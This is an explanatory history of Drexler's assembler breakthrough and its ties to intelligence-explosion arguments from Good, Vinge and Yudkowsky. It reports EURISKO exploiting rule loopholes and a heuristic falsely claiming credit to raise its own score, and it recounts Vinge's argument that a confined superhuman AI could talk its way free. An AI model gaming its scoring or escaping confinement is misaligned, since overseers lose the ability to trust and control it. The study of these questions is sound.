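# Drexler's "assembler breakthrough" and its part in the history of the intelligence explosion idea

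## What was the assembler breakthrough, and why did Drexler expect it to be sudden?

The assembler breakthrough is K. Eric Drexler's name for the arrival of the first working general-purpose assemblers, which he expected within decades. An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that bonds atoms or small molecules into place under programmed control, much as a factory robot arm places parts. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler forecast that technology would advance suddenly when assemblers appeared, because they could copy themselves and designs for their products would already exist. The forecast is part of the history of AI because some of the people who later argued about sudden, self-reinforcing progress in machine intelligence knew the book well. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described such progress in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway growth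 in intelligence once machines can design better machines than people can.

Drexler, an American engineer, first published the technical core of his proposal in a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, written at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) argued that people's learning to design proteins would give them a route to building machines with every atom in a chosen place. The book, written for general readers, followed five years later with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. By then Drexler was a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003).

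### The path from proteins to assemblers

Drexler started from molecular machines that already exist. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. Chapter 1 of *Engines* presents it as proof that a molecular machine can follow a program and build complex molecules. Proteins also serve as motors, struts and cords. Biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty pieces and mixed the pieces in a test tube, where they formed working ribosomes again, so machinery of this kind can assemble itself.

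The path begins with new proteins, but chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that design is a different problem from prediction, because an engineer can choose chains that fold predictably instead of having to explain the ones evolution produced. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, about 10^600 would be usable.

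Engineers would next combine designed proteins into programmable machines. Such a machine would grip a large molecule, place a small one against a chosen spot and bond the two, then repeat these steps as instructed. Enzymes already split and join molecules, and ribosomes already follow programs; the new machine would do both. It could build small solid objects out of metal, ceramic or diamond, which no ribosome can make. Protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, so engineers would use them to build a second generation from tougher materials. These second-generation machines could work in acid or in a vacuum, with the reactive molecules that chemists use as reagents. Those that build other structures are the assemblers. Drexler compared the sequence to the history of toolmaking, in which engineers used metal tools to shape better metal tools, and computers to design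 better computers. He expected the results to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years".

In his 1981 paper, Drexler acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy and offering no proof. He reasoned that people accept many unbuilt devices as possible without proof, just as nobody doubts that a clockmaker could make a clock from zirconium. A skeptic, he wrote, would have to maintain that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Later critics mostly disputed whether protein machines could build that second generation.

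### Generality, replication and design-ahead

The steps from protein to assembler might take decades, and Drexler expected each to bring its own rewards. But he expected the change at the end to be sudden, for three separate reasons.

One reason Drexler expected a sudden breakthrough was that assemblers would be general. A lathe makes only what a blade can cut and a ribosome makes only protein chains, but assemblers, he wrote in chapter 1 of *Engines of Creation*, would let people build "almost anything we can design - including more assemblers". Medicine, computing, spaceflight and weapons all depend on how well people can arrange atoms, so a single invention would advance all of them at about the same time. Summaries often overstate the claim. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines* only in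 a section heading, and that Drexler concedes in his notes that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His argument requires only that they can build most useful products and more assemblers.

Generality would change little without replication, because a single assembler is very slow. At a million atoms a second, about the pace of a fast enzyme, it would need roughly 1.6 billion years to put together one gram of carbon. A replicator is a system that can build a complete copy of itself from available materials, energy and instructions. The one Drexler described in chapter 4 contains about a billion atoms, so at a million atoms a second it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes. Ten hours is enough for 36 rounds of copying. The first machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also builds copies, the population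 doubles each round and reaches 2^36, about 68.7 billion.

| Time elapsed | Copies if only the first machine builds | Replicators if every machine builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20,000 seconds (5.6 hours) | 20 | about 1.05 million |
| 36,000 seconds (10 hours) | 36 | about 68.7 billion |

The 68.7 billion machines would still be hard to see. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-14 grams, so the whole population would weigh little more than a milligram. It would pass a gram before the thirteenth hour and a metric ton after about eighteen. Drexler continued the calculation until the replicators outweighed the Earth, in less than two days. He meant the result to be absurd, since the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before. Replicators multiply until they lack room, energy or raw material. Bacteria double at about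 the same rate in good conditions without overrunning the planet. Supplies can also run out suddenly, because each doubling uses as much material as all the earlier doublings together. A bottle that is half full at the start of one round can be empty soon after. Replication can turn one machine into an industrial quantity very quickly, but after that, output depends on how fast people can supply feedstock and power.

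Bacteria also show why replication is not enough for a sudden breakthrough. They have been able to multiply exponentially for billions of years, yet they still make only what cells make. Even a billion assemblers would have little effect without useful products to build, and engineers would ordinarily need years to work out what the new tool was good for. Drexler thought they could do much of that work by designing and simulating products before the tools to build them existed. He called this design-ahead.

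In Chapter 1, Drexler gave the example of a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide, a descendant of the brass calculating engines that Charles Babbage designed in the 1800s. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to travel in such a small machine, so it would be faster than the electronic computers of 1986. Nobody could build it, but an engineer could reason about it because the laws that govern its rods and switches were already known.

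In the chapter 3 section "The Assembler Breakthrough" and its endnote, Drexler applied this to a whole technology. Designers could settle on a standard assembler, specifying its abilities before anyone had made one, and accumulate a library of finished designs for it. Each design would in effect be a set of instructions for the assembler. Once the first real assembler worked, its owners (Drexler's "leading force") could copy it and start building from the library. In the endnote, Drexler called the result an "unusually abrupt change". In earlier technologies, products and the means of making them had matured together over decades, but here many product designs would be finished before the first assembler existed.

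It is unclear how much of the library would work on the first day. The designs would be only as reliable as the simulations behind them, and designers may misjudge the abilities of an assembler nobody has built. Drexler later produced the most detailed design-ahead in the field, the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). It includes a manipulator arm 100 nanometers long, with about four million atoms in 49 parts. Freitas and Merkle report his calculation that the arm might position molecules with an error rate of one in 10^15. The design is worked out much further than a sketch, but it covers only one component and leaves out the base, the controls and the power supply.

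### Copying does not improve the machine

Replication does not improve an assembler's design. An assembler that executes its instructions perfectly produces another with the same speed, range of reactions and faults, so 36 doublings turn one assembler into 68.7 billion that are no better than the first. People often summarize Drexler's argument as a story about assemblers that improve themselves, which confuses replication with design.

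Assemblers could build a better assembler only after someone or something had designed it, though they could help indirectly by making faster computers and finer instruments. Drexler's notes also allow that people could direct assemblers to expand their own toolkits by assembling new tools, but those tools would also have to be designed. In *Engines*, design is the job of engineers or of automated engineering, his term for computer systems that do engineering design with little or no human help. Living things improve through random copying errors and natural selection, but this is slow, and Drexler wanted to prevent it in assemblers. He expected them to need error-checking machinery like that of cells, which in some cases miscopy DNA less than once in 10^11 operations.

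After the breakthrough, the number of machines grows exponentially until supplies run short. Their quality rises steeply at first, as the stored designs go into production, and then at the rate new designs appear. The doubling calculation does not imply that this rate will accelerate.

### The dispute over feasibility

All of this supposes that assemblers are possible. The best-known person to deny it was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001, he considered how soon the world would see Drexler's robots and wrote, "The simple answer is never." Hal Finney (2001) copied the core of the article into an email discussion that August. Smalley argued that to put one atom in its place, a machine must also control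 all the atoms around it, and so needs a manipulator for each. The manipulators are made of atoms themselves and cannot all fit into a space a nanometer across (the "fat fingers" problem). They will also tend to bond to the atom they carry and fail to release it ("sticky fingers").

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He wrote that his proposed assemblers neither have nor need such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and don't need to be held separately. The 1981 paper supports him on this point, since it already describes machines that position "reactive groups". Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two partners, one fixed to a surface and the other on a single tip. They also note that experimenters had already carried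 out one such reaction with a scanning tunneling microscope, which can move single atoms and molecules with a fine needle.

Smalley then changed his argument. If an assembler works like an enzyme, he wrote in the exchange that Baum introduced, it needs water, and biology in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If it works without water, it depends on a kind of chemistry nobody knows. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley agreed that two molecules pushed together will react, but said they would usually react in the wrong way, and that the reactions a machine could rely on would make "a very, very short list".

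How long that list is seems to me the question on which the exchange turned, and neither man settled it.

The range of reactions an assembler can perform bears directly on how sudden the breakthrough would be. An assembler limited to a short list of reactions is no longer general. If the list lacks even one reaction needed to make the assembler's own parts, the machine also cannot copy itself or use a library of designs meant for a more general assembler. Freitas and Merkle appeal to the ribosome, which builds precise structures one unit at a time without trouble from fat or sticky fingers. The ribosome shows that programmed assembly is possible, but it makes only one class of molecule, so it doesn't show whether a machine could do the same with diamond.

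The physicist Richard Jones was more moderate. In "Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems", a post on his blog Soft Machines, he wrote that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break physical laws and that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he thought the machines would be far harder to build than their supporters believed. Surfaces attract each other strongly at that scale, and the constant jostling of molecules disturbs small moving parts, especially at room temperature. He also wrote that many vital components in *Nanosystems* remained "black boxes", and that nobody had explained how to get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones, a step Drexler had defended by analogy in 1981. In the comments, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, added that no experimenter had yet demonstrated any of the bond-making steps that *Nanosystems*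 outlines.

If Jones is right, assemblers are still possible, but the breakthrough is less likely to be a single event. If each reaction takes years to master, the first assemblers will handle a few materials under special conditions, and engineers will widen that range bit by bit, revising the library as they go. The US National Research Council committee that reviewed the subject for *A Matter of Size* (2006) also reached no verdict. It found the reliability of such manufacturing systems very hard to predict and asked for experiments. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, quoted the passage and approved of the call for laboratory work.

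By then, Drexler had changed his view of the machines. In *Engines* he had warned of what became known as gray goo, tough, tiny replicators that escape control and consume the living world. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called that scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he added that physical law does not forbid it.

Drexler was defending "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory with nanoscale parts fixed inside it would be simpler and more efficient, and, like a printer, it would not move around. The number of factories could still double repeatedly because, as Drexler had told Smalley, nanofactories could make more nanofactories. The doubling time would depend on how long a factory takes to build another and how quickly its owners supply it. If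 each doubling took a day, the 36 doublings would take 36 days instead of ten hours, which is still very fast for industry.

### Molecular engineering in 2026

Forty years after the book, there has been little progress on the hard machines. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) credits Drexler with notable early work but reports "little success in producing working nanomachines of the types originally envisaged". The paper reviews the biological side of the field, where there has been much more progress.

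DNA origami is one of its main techniques. Researchers mix a long single strand of DNA with many short strands. Each short strand binds to two distant stretches of the long one and holds them together, so the long strand folds into a planned two- or three-dimensional shape. Free software now works out the short strands from a drawing, other programs simulate how the finished object will bend, and bacteria can produce the DNA in bulk. The designer controls the structure down to the single nucleotide. This is design-ahead on a small scale, because researchers can simulate an object days or weeks before they have made it.

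Protein design, the first step on Drexler's path, has become a discipline. When the journal *Protein Engineering* began in 1986, the phrase "protein engineering" had appeared fewer than thirty times in the scientific literature, according to the status report *Protein engineering*. Researchers have since used computers to design mechanical parts made of protein. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* describes 26 ring-shaped rotors made to fit around protein axles. All 26 dissolved properly, and six had the size profile that the design predicted. Drexler was right when he wrote in 1981 that even a low success rate would lead to an accumulation of working designs. Bradford and colleagues also describe AI tools that learn from large biological datasets and supplement the older physics-based methods.

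These objects work in water and do not place atoms one by one into ceramic or diamond. Chemists have also borrowed Drexler's word "assembler" for narrower devices. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* concerns a system that makes one kind of product, and describes the catalytic use of molecular machines as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage. None of these devices can make a wide enough range of products to set off a breakthrough in Drexler's sense.

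Drexler's forecast of ten to fifty years ran from 1996 to 2036, so it has not yet failed. Freitas and Merkle made a more specific forecast, that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory would appear between 2015 and 2019, which has failed. They noted that 45 years separated the first hand-operated replicator built from large parts, in 1957, from the first fully automatic one, in 2002. They then added 45 years to the date of experiments in the early 1970s, in which biologists had put together a living amoeba from the parts of others. They also thought the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty. For Drexler's forecast to come true, engineers have ten years left to get from protein and DNA to the tougher machines that he expected protein to build.

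## Did Engines of Creation already describe an intelligence explosion?

Assemblers that copy themselves become more numerous but no better, so the pace of improvement after the breakthrough depends on who or what designs the next machine. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected computers to take over most of the design work and assemblers to make those computers far faster. That comes close to Good's intelligence explosion, but Drexler wrote mostly about accelerating engineering and only briefly about machines that make each other more intelligent.

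### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, presented his ideas in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published them in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

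The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't guarantee that each new machine will improve on the last by as much as the last improved on its predecessor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the main open question and describes a case in which growth stalls. Suppose the gain from design work grows only as the natural logarithm of the work. A machine that spends 1,000 units of work on improving itself then gains about 6.91 units. If it adds those to its next effort, the gain rises only to about 6.915, and growth has practically stopped. An explosion needs much better returns than that. Good guessed that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent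 one, but he gave no evidence for it.

Good also saw that hardware could be part of the process, and wrote that a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Drexler's argument is largely about where such equipment would come from.

### Technical AI and social AI

Chapter 5 of *Engines*, "Thinking Machines", distinguishes technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Technical AI leads toward automated engineering and scientific research, while social AI leads toward machines that could pass Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

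Drexler thought advanced automated engineering might well be easier than passing Turing's test. A machine that passes the test has to imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking as well as being intelligent, whereas a design program only has to produce designs that work. He also thought technical AI would matter more in the race to build assemblers. Good had expected language to be essential from the start, partly because people would need it to teach the machine. AI has developed more as Good expected, since the systems that now do the widest range of technical work are language models.

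### EURISKO as evidence

Drexler pointed to EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, to show that a computer could invent things. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme examples of a concept. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used fixed heuristics to rediscover arithmetic and prime numbers, but it produced few good ideas once it moved beyond the set theory those heuristics were written for. Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so the program could apply heuristics to one another, create new ones and score how useful each had been.

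EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes typing in 146 concepts from the game and giving the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into new design rules. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five. It had enough ships to withstand the losses, and after four exchanges it led by 46 ships to one.

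EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984) reports that the organizers then asked Lenat not to come back.

Lenat described this as joint work with the program. EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every twelve hours he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, a contributor suspects that even 40 percent is too generous to the program, because Lenat was promoting his software. Either way, EURISKO is better evidence that design tools can help engineers than that software can do engineering without engineers.

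EURISKO's winning ideas also came from loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real ships. He also warned that a discovery program cannot go beyond its simulator, so one given a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's. This is a serious problem for design-ahead, because a program that searches a flawed simulation of molecules for the best design may first find designs that exploit the flaws.

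EURISKO had some success closer to real engineering. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report that it produced novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices. Drexler also cited its work on electronics. Lenat estimated that about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

The program was much less successful at improving itself. Lenat had stored its control procedure in a form it could edit, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". Johnson reports that it did make some parts of itself more efficient. He also describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its own score by finding the concepts with the highest scores and entering its name as their creator. People also had to enter many concepts by hand for each new subject. According to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, this led Lenat to start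 Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts.

### From design tools to a plateau

Drexler expected EURISKO's successors to suggest designs and fill in the details of human ideas, until automated engineering systems could "pull ahead on their own". His forecast did not require EURISKO itself to improve much further. Long before then, better design tools would help people design proteins and molecular machines, so the first assembler would arrive sooner. The same tools would also increase the number of designs ready when it arrived, which would make the jump after the breakthrough larger.

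AI would hasten the development of assemblers, which would then build computers far smaller and faster than any made before. Those computers would in turn speed up AI. Automated engineering systems running on them would produce designs much faster, and assemblers would build the results, including better equipment for the design systems.

Drexler expected this to end eventually. In chapter 5 he predicted a "great upward leap" that would take many technologies to the limits set by natural law, where progress would halt on a "lofty plateau of achievement". No engineer, however intelligent, could send a signal faster than light, for instance, or make a material stronger than its chemical bonds allow.

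### A year of engineering in ten seconds

Drexler estimated how fast the leap would be by comparing nerves with electronics. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 meters a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Experimental electronic switches already responded about a hundred million times faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Signal speed was therefore the tighter limit, so an electronic device organized like a brain should run about a million times as fast as a brain.

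An engineer who works eight hours a day, every day of the year, works about 10.5 million seconds a year (365 × 8 × 3,600). A machine working a million times faster would do the same work in about ten seconds, and more than three centuries of work in an hour. Drexler added a remark by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that if engineers can put one mind in a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building.

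Good had also expected computer pulses to be about a million times faster than the brain's, but he thought a machine would probably need a vast number of parts working in parallel too, because the human cortex has billions of neurons working at once. Drexler assumed a device with one switch for every synapse, and a tiny computer and assemblers beside each switch to rewire it as the machine learns. Only assemblers could build such a device, so the estimate describes AI after the breakthrough and cannot show how quickly AI would bring the breakthrough about.

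Heat matters little. Drexler imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that used fifteen megawatts and was cooled by three tons of water flowing through it each minute. The figures are consistent, since that much power would warm that much water by 70 to 80 °C. Even if overheating forced the machine to run a hundred times slower, it would do a year's work in under eighteen minutes.

Experiments are a bigger difficulty. If an engineer spends just 1 percent of the year waiting for tests that nobody can speed up, a year's work still takes at least 29 hours, and the millionfold speed-up shrinks to less than a hundredfold. Drexler replied that engineers test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Assemblers would make parts to exact specifications, so designers could rely more on simulation. Assemblers could also build microscopic apparatus in minutes, and a million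 experiments could run at once.

Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. A machine that does a year's thinking in ten seconds could do sixty years' worth during a ten-minute wait for apparatus. A project that needed 100 such tests in sequence would take about 17 hours. That would still transform engineering, but the tests would take up nearly all of that time, so even faster thinking would add almost nothing.

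The estimate depends most on software. A millionfold speed-up multiplies whatever ability a program already has, and Drexler simply assumed that someone would have written a program that could do an engineer's job. EURISKO, which had a person checking its work twice a day, was far from being able to do that job.

### AI systems that build better AI systems

The argument in chapter 5 differs from Good's in what improves, what feeds back and what brings growth to an end.

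| | Good's 1965 argument | *Engines of Creation*, chapter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The intelligence of machines | The speed of design work, and the technology it produces |
| What feeds back | Each machine designs a more intelligent one | Design tools hasten assemblers, which build faster computers for design tools |
| What ends the growth | Good names no limit when he states the argument | Natural law |

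The plateau is the least important of these differences, because physical limits would also apply to Good's machines, and the feedback matters more. In Drexler's account, most of the gain comes from one change, replacing slow nerve signals with electronic ones. Faster engineers could design still better computers, but they could not repeat that gain, because their signals would already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Drexler thought a more compact device might run ten million times faster than a brain, only ten times his cautious figure. Any large gain after that would have to come from more machines or more intelligent programs.

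Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of technology or the economy. By that standard, most of chapter 5 describes an extreme speed-up. Machines do the designing, but the argument would still work if they never became smarter than a good human engineer.

Drexler supplied the missing step in chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", where he wrote that AI systems could build better AI systems, which would allow an "explosion of capability". This is recursive self-improvement, and essentially Good's argument. *Engines* therefore did describe an intelligence explosion, but Drexler did not work it out as he had the doubling of replicators or the speed of a sapphire computer. He did not estimate how much better each AI system would be than the one that designed it, a question Good had also left open.

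Drexler's notes to chapter 5 cite Turing, Minsky, McCarthy and Lenat, but not Good. He may still have known Good's argument or reached the idea independently.

### The leading force

Drexler brought up the explosion of capability because he was worried about who would control it. He used the term "leading force" for whichever organization or group of states developed assemblers first. In chapter 11 he warned that a state in this position could quickly build a "decisive military force". With replicating assemblers, it would not need years to expand its arms factories, and the designs for new weapons could be ready in advance. AI made the danger greater, and he had already warned in chapter 5 that technical AI could upset the military balance by giving one side "a sudden, massive lead".

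Drexler thought the leading force could find a middle course between releasing assemblers to everyone and locking them away. It could build limited assemblers, which could make certain useful products but not general-purpose replicators. It could also hand out sealed laboratories. Drexler described one as a computer accessory the size of a thumb, with assemblers working in a tiny space inside. A researcher would direct them from a computer and receive the results as data. If anyone tried to break the laboratory open, it would destroy its contents. Many people could then learn to use assemblers without being able to take one out.

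Both tactics take time to prepare, so they are most useful to a leading force whose rivals are well behind. They also suit assemblers better than AI. A sealed laboratory is safe because objects stay inside and only information comes out. But an AI system produces information, and a design or advice can do harm once someone acts on it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later rejected the idea that people could safely confine machines more intelligent than themselves.

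## How did the idea reach people who argued about AI takeoff?

Vinge named Drexler when he rejected confinement, so that link between *Engines of Creation* and later arguments about AI is on record. The evidence for other links is weaker. Around 2000, many of the people arguing about AI takeoff (the rise of machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it) belonged to the same small circle as Drexler, going to the same meetings and writing to the same email lists. They had probably met his argument, but that doesn't show it influenced them. In a few cases the only evidence is that an argument resembles his, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

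### MIT and the Foresight Institute

The earliest circle was the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group, a student activity of the mid-1980s. Garfinkel, who was a student at MIT when it began, described it in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in the Whole Earth Review in 1990. Its handouts showed gears, bearings and memory circuits made of atoms, but he recalled the members as computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. They spent little time on whether a particular device would work, because they assumed that if it didn't, another would. They wanted to know how such machines would affect medicine, industry and war, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

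Garfinkel was not neutral, since he called the group's successors a cult. But Drexler, replying in the same issue, agreed that computer scientists were common among his supporters. He said they were really engineers, who valued tiny, fast, controllable things and were used to technological revolutions. His book, though about chemistry, thus found early readers in the field where people also thought about AI.

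Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to help society prepare for the technologies in the book. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian W. Patrick McCray traces Drexler's public role back to the space-colony movement of the 1970s, where he was active as a student. McCray uses the word "visioneer" for someone who does technical design and also builds a following for it, and Drexler built his following through Foresight.

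*Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, argues that people should pay attention to nanotechnology before it exists, to get a head start on understanding it and deciding what to do. The three writers called their own time the "pre-breakthrough era". They also made the breakthrough sound less abrupt than Drexler had in 1986. Better molecular machines would help build still better ones, but this would take years or decades and feel gradual in daily life, and would look like one great breakthrough only in retrospect.

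Foresight published a newsletter and background papers, and held conferences and gatherings for its supporters. It also followed AI. One of its news items, *Automated Engineering with Genetic Algorithms*, reported that a researcher at the University of Wisconsin had used software to design a diesel engine that produced half the soot and burned 15 percent less fuel. Foresight presented this as an early case of the automated engineering Drexler had anticipated.

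By 2000 the Foresight Institute was discussing runaway AI directly. The program for its *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), a Palo Alto meeting titled "Confronting Singularity", includes a session by the AI developer Peter Voss. He asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive within five to thirty years. He wrote that such an AI could redesign itself much better than people could, and that it was hard to see how anyone could contain, control or outsmart it. In another session, Josh Hall pointed out that mature nanotechnology might let anyone build a spaceship in a garage, and asked who would be able to design it.

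The gathering is good evidence that people who expected assemblers also talked about recursive self-improvement, but weak evidence that they got the idea from thinking about assemblers. "Singularity" was Vinge's word, so by then Foresight was also getting ideas about AI from outside.

### What Vinge took from Drexler

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and that runaway progress would follow. He wrote that Drexler had "provided spectacular insight about how far technical improvement may go". According to Vinge, Drexler also expected superhuman intelligences soon and saw them as a threat, but believed that people could use their results safely by imposing rules on the machines or physically confining them. Vinge described this as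 Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

Vinge argued that "confinement is intrinsically impractical" for a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Ten years of the prisoners' thinking would take just over five minutes of the masters' time. He argued that rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competitors would build the more able one.

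The prisoner in the house thinks faster than a person but no better. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and noted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would not arrive at human insights. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and Vinge thought it was the better guide to the future. In his terms, Drexler's high-speed automated engineer is only weakly superhuman.

The firmest early link is Vinge's citation of Drexler, but it is narrow. Vinge cited him on the limits of technology and on control, but took the idea of a runaway from Good, whom he quoted at length, and the trend in computer hardware from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Vinge also said that without superhuman minds, progress would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a description that would fit an assembler breakthrough without AI.

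### The extropians

The extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California in the late 1980s, had a magazine, *Extropy*, and later an email list. They hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human life, including aging and death, and nanotechnology was one of the technologies they counted on most.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) shows how far Drexler's circle overlapped with the people debating the singularity. Robin Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Drexler, Good, Moravec, Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as Pergamit and Mark Miller, who both worked with Foresight. Thirteen of them sent comments, and in September 1998 anyone could join two weeks of open debate on the extropians' list. The invitations show only whom Hanson thought worth asking, but a parody that someone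 posted during the debate, *Singularity debate*, relied on readers already knowing Drexler's argument. It includes a Singularity of Drexler's beside Hanson's and Yudkowsky's, in which complete control over the structure of matter "and also much computing power" comes first and high-speed intelligence follows.

Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy, argued in his comment that either nanotechnology or superintelligence would fairly soon lead to the other. Assemblers would provide more than enough computing hardware, and he guessed that superhuman AI might follow within a few years. With assemblers alone, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because complicated machines would still be hard to design. Drexler had proposed automated engineering to solve the same problem. *Singularity: Vinge responds* did not rely on assemblers. In it, Vinge reduced his claim to two points,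 that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of progress, and that it would bring kinds of progress harder for people to understand than any in the past.

The assembler route still appeared in early 2002 in *Paths to the Singularity*, a message to SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky had set up. The message describes assemblers multiplying very quickly and then building anything that anyone can design. The writer thought that if assemblers brought on a singularity, it would be through a massive increase in computing power before anything else. This is the clearest case of someone using Drexler's breakthrough as the trigger for an AI takeoff, though it was only one of several paths the writer listed.

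### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he began posting about the Singularity. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. Ten days later, in a discussion of nanotechnology, he argued that progress would run away once computers did the research. Computers double in power every eighteen months. When they do the research, each doubling still takes eighteen months of their subjective time, but less and less real time. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to three years.

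The argument assumes that hardware research needs only thinking, and that each doubling takes no more thought than the last. It doesn't depend on assemblers. Yudkowsky even used it to dismiss the nanotechnological society in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, writing that superhuman minds would appear before nanotechnology had become so familiar.

Yudkowsky knew Drexler's work, and a much later remark of his implies that he read *Engines* when he was about twelve. But the book influenced his fears more visibly than his account of how an AI would improve. In *Engines*, Drexler proposed "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would stop dangerous replicators much as an immune system stops germs. A January 1999 post to the extropians' list, apparently by Yudkowsky, called them "a pipe dream" because they might stop assemblers that had malfunctioned, but not ones that an army had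 designed to win. The post praised only one analysis, "Nanotechnology and International Security", Mark Gubrud's paper for Foresight's 1997 conference. Gubrud expected fast-changing, secret arsenals to shorten warning times and weaken each side's confidence that it could retaliate, until a runaway crisis led to rearmament and war. His paper also contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

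In early 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving until the Singularity at 30 percent or less. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He said he was not choosy about what kind of Singularity he got because he expected the war to come first.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) urged reaching AI before nanotechnology. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He expected assemblers to give attackers an advantage that no defense could match, and he thought a powerful enough superhuman mind could prevent the catastrophe. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and explained that these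 were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely dates.

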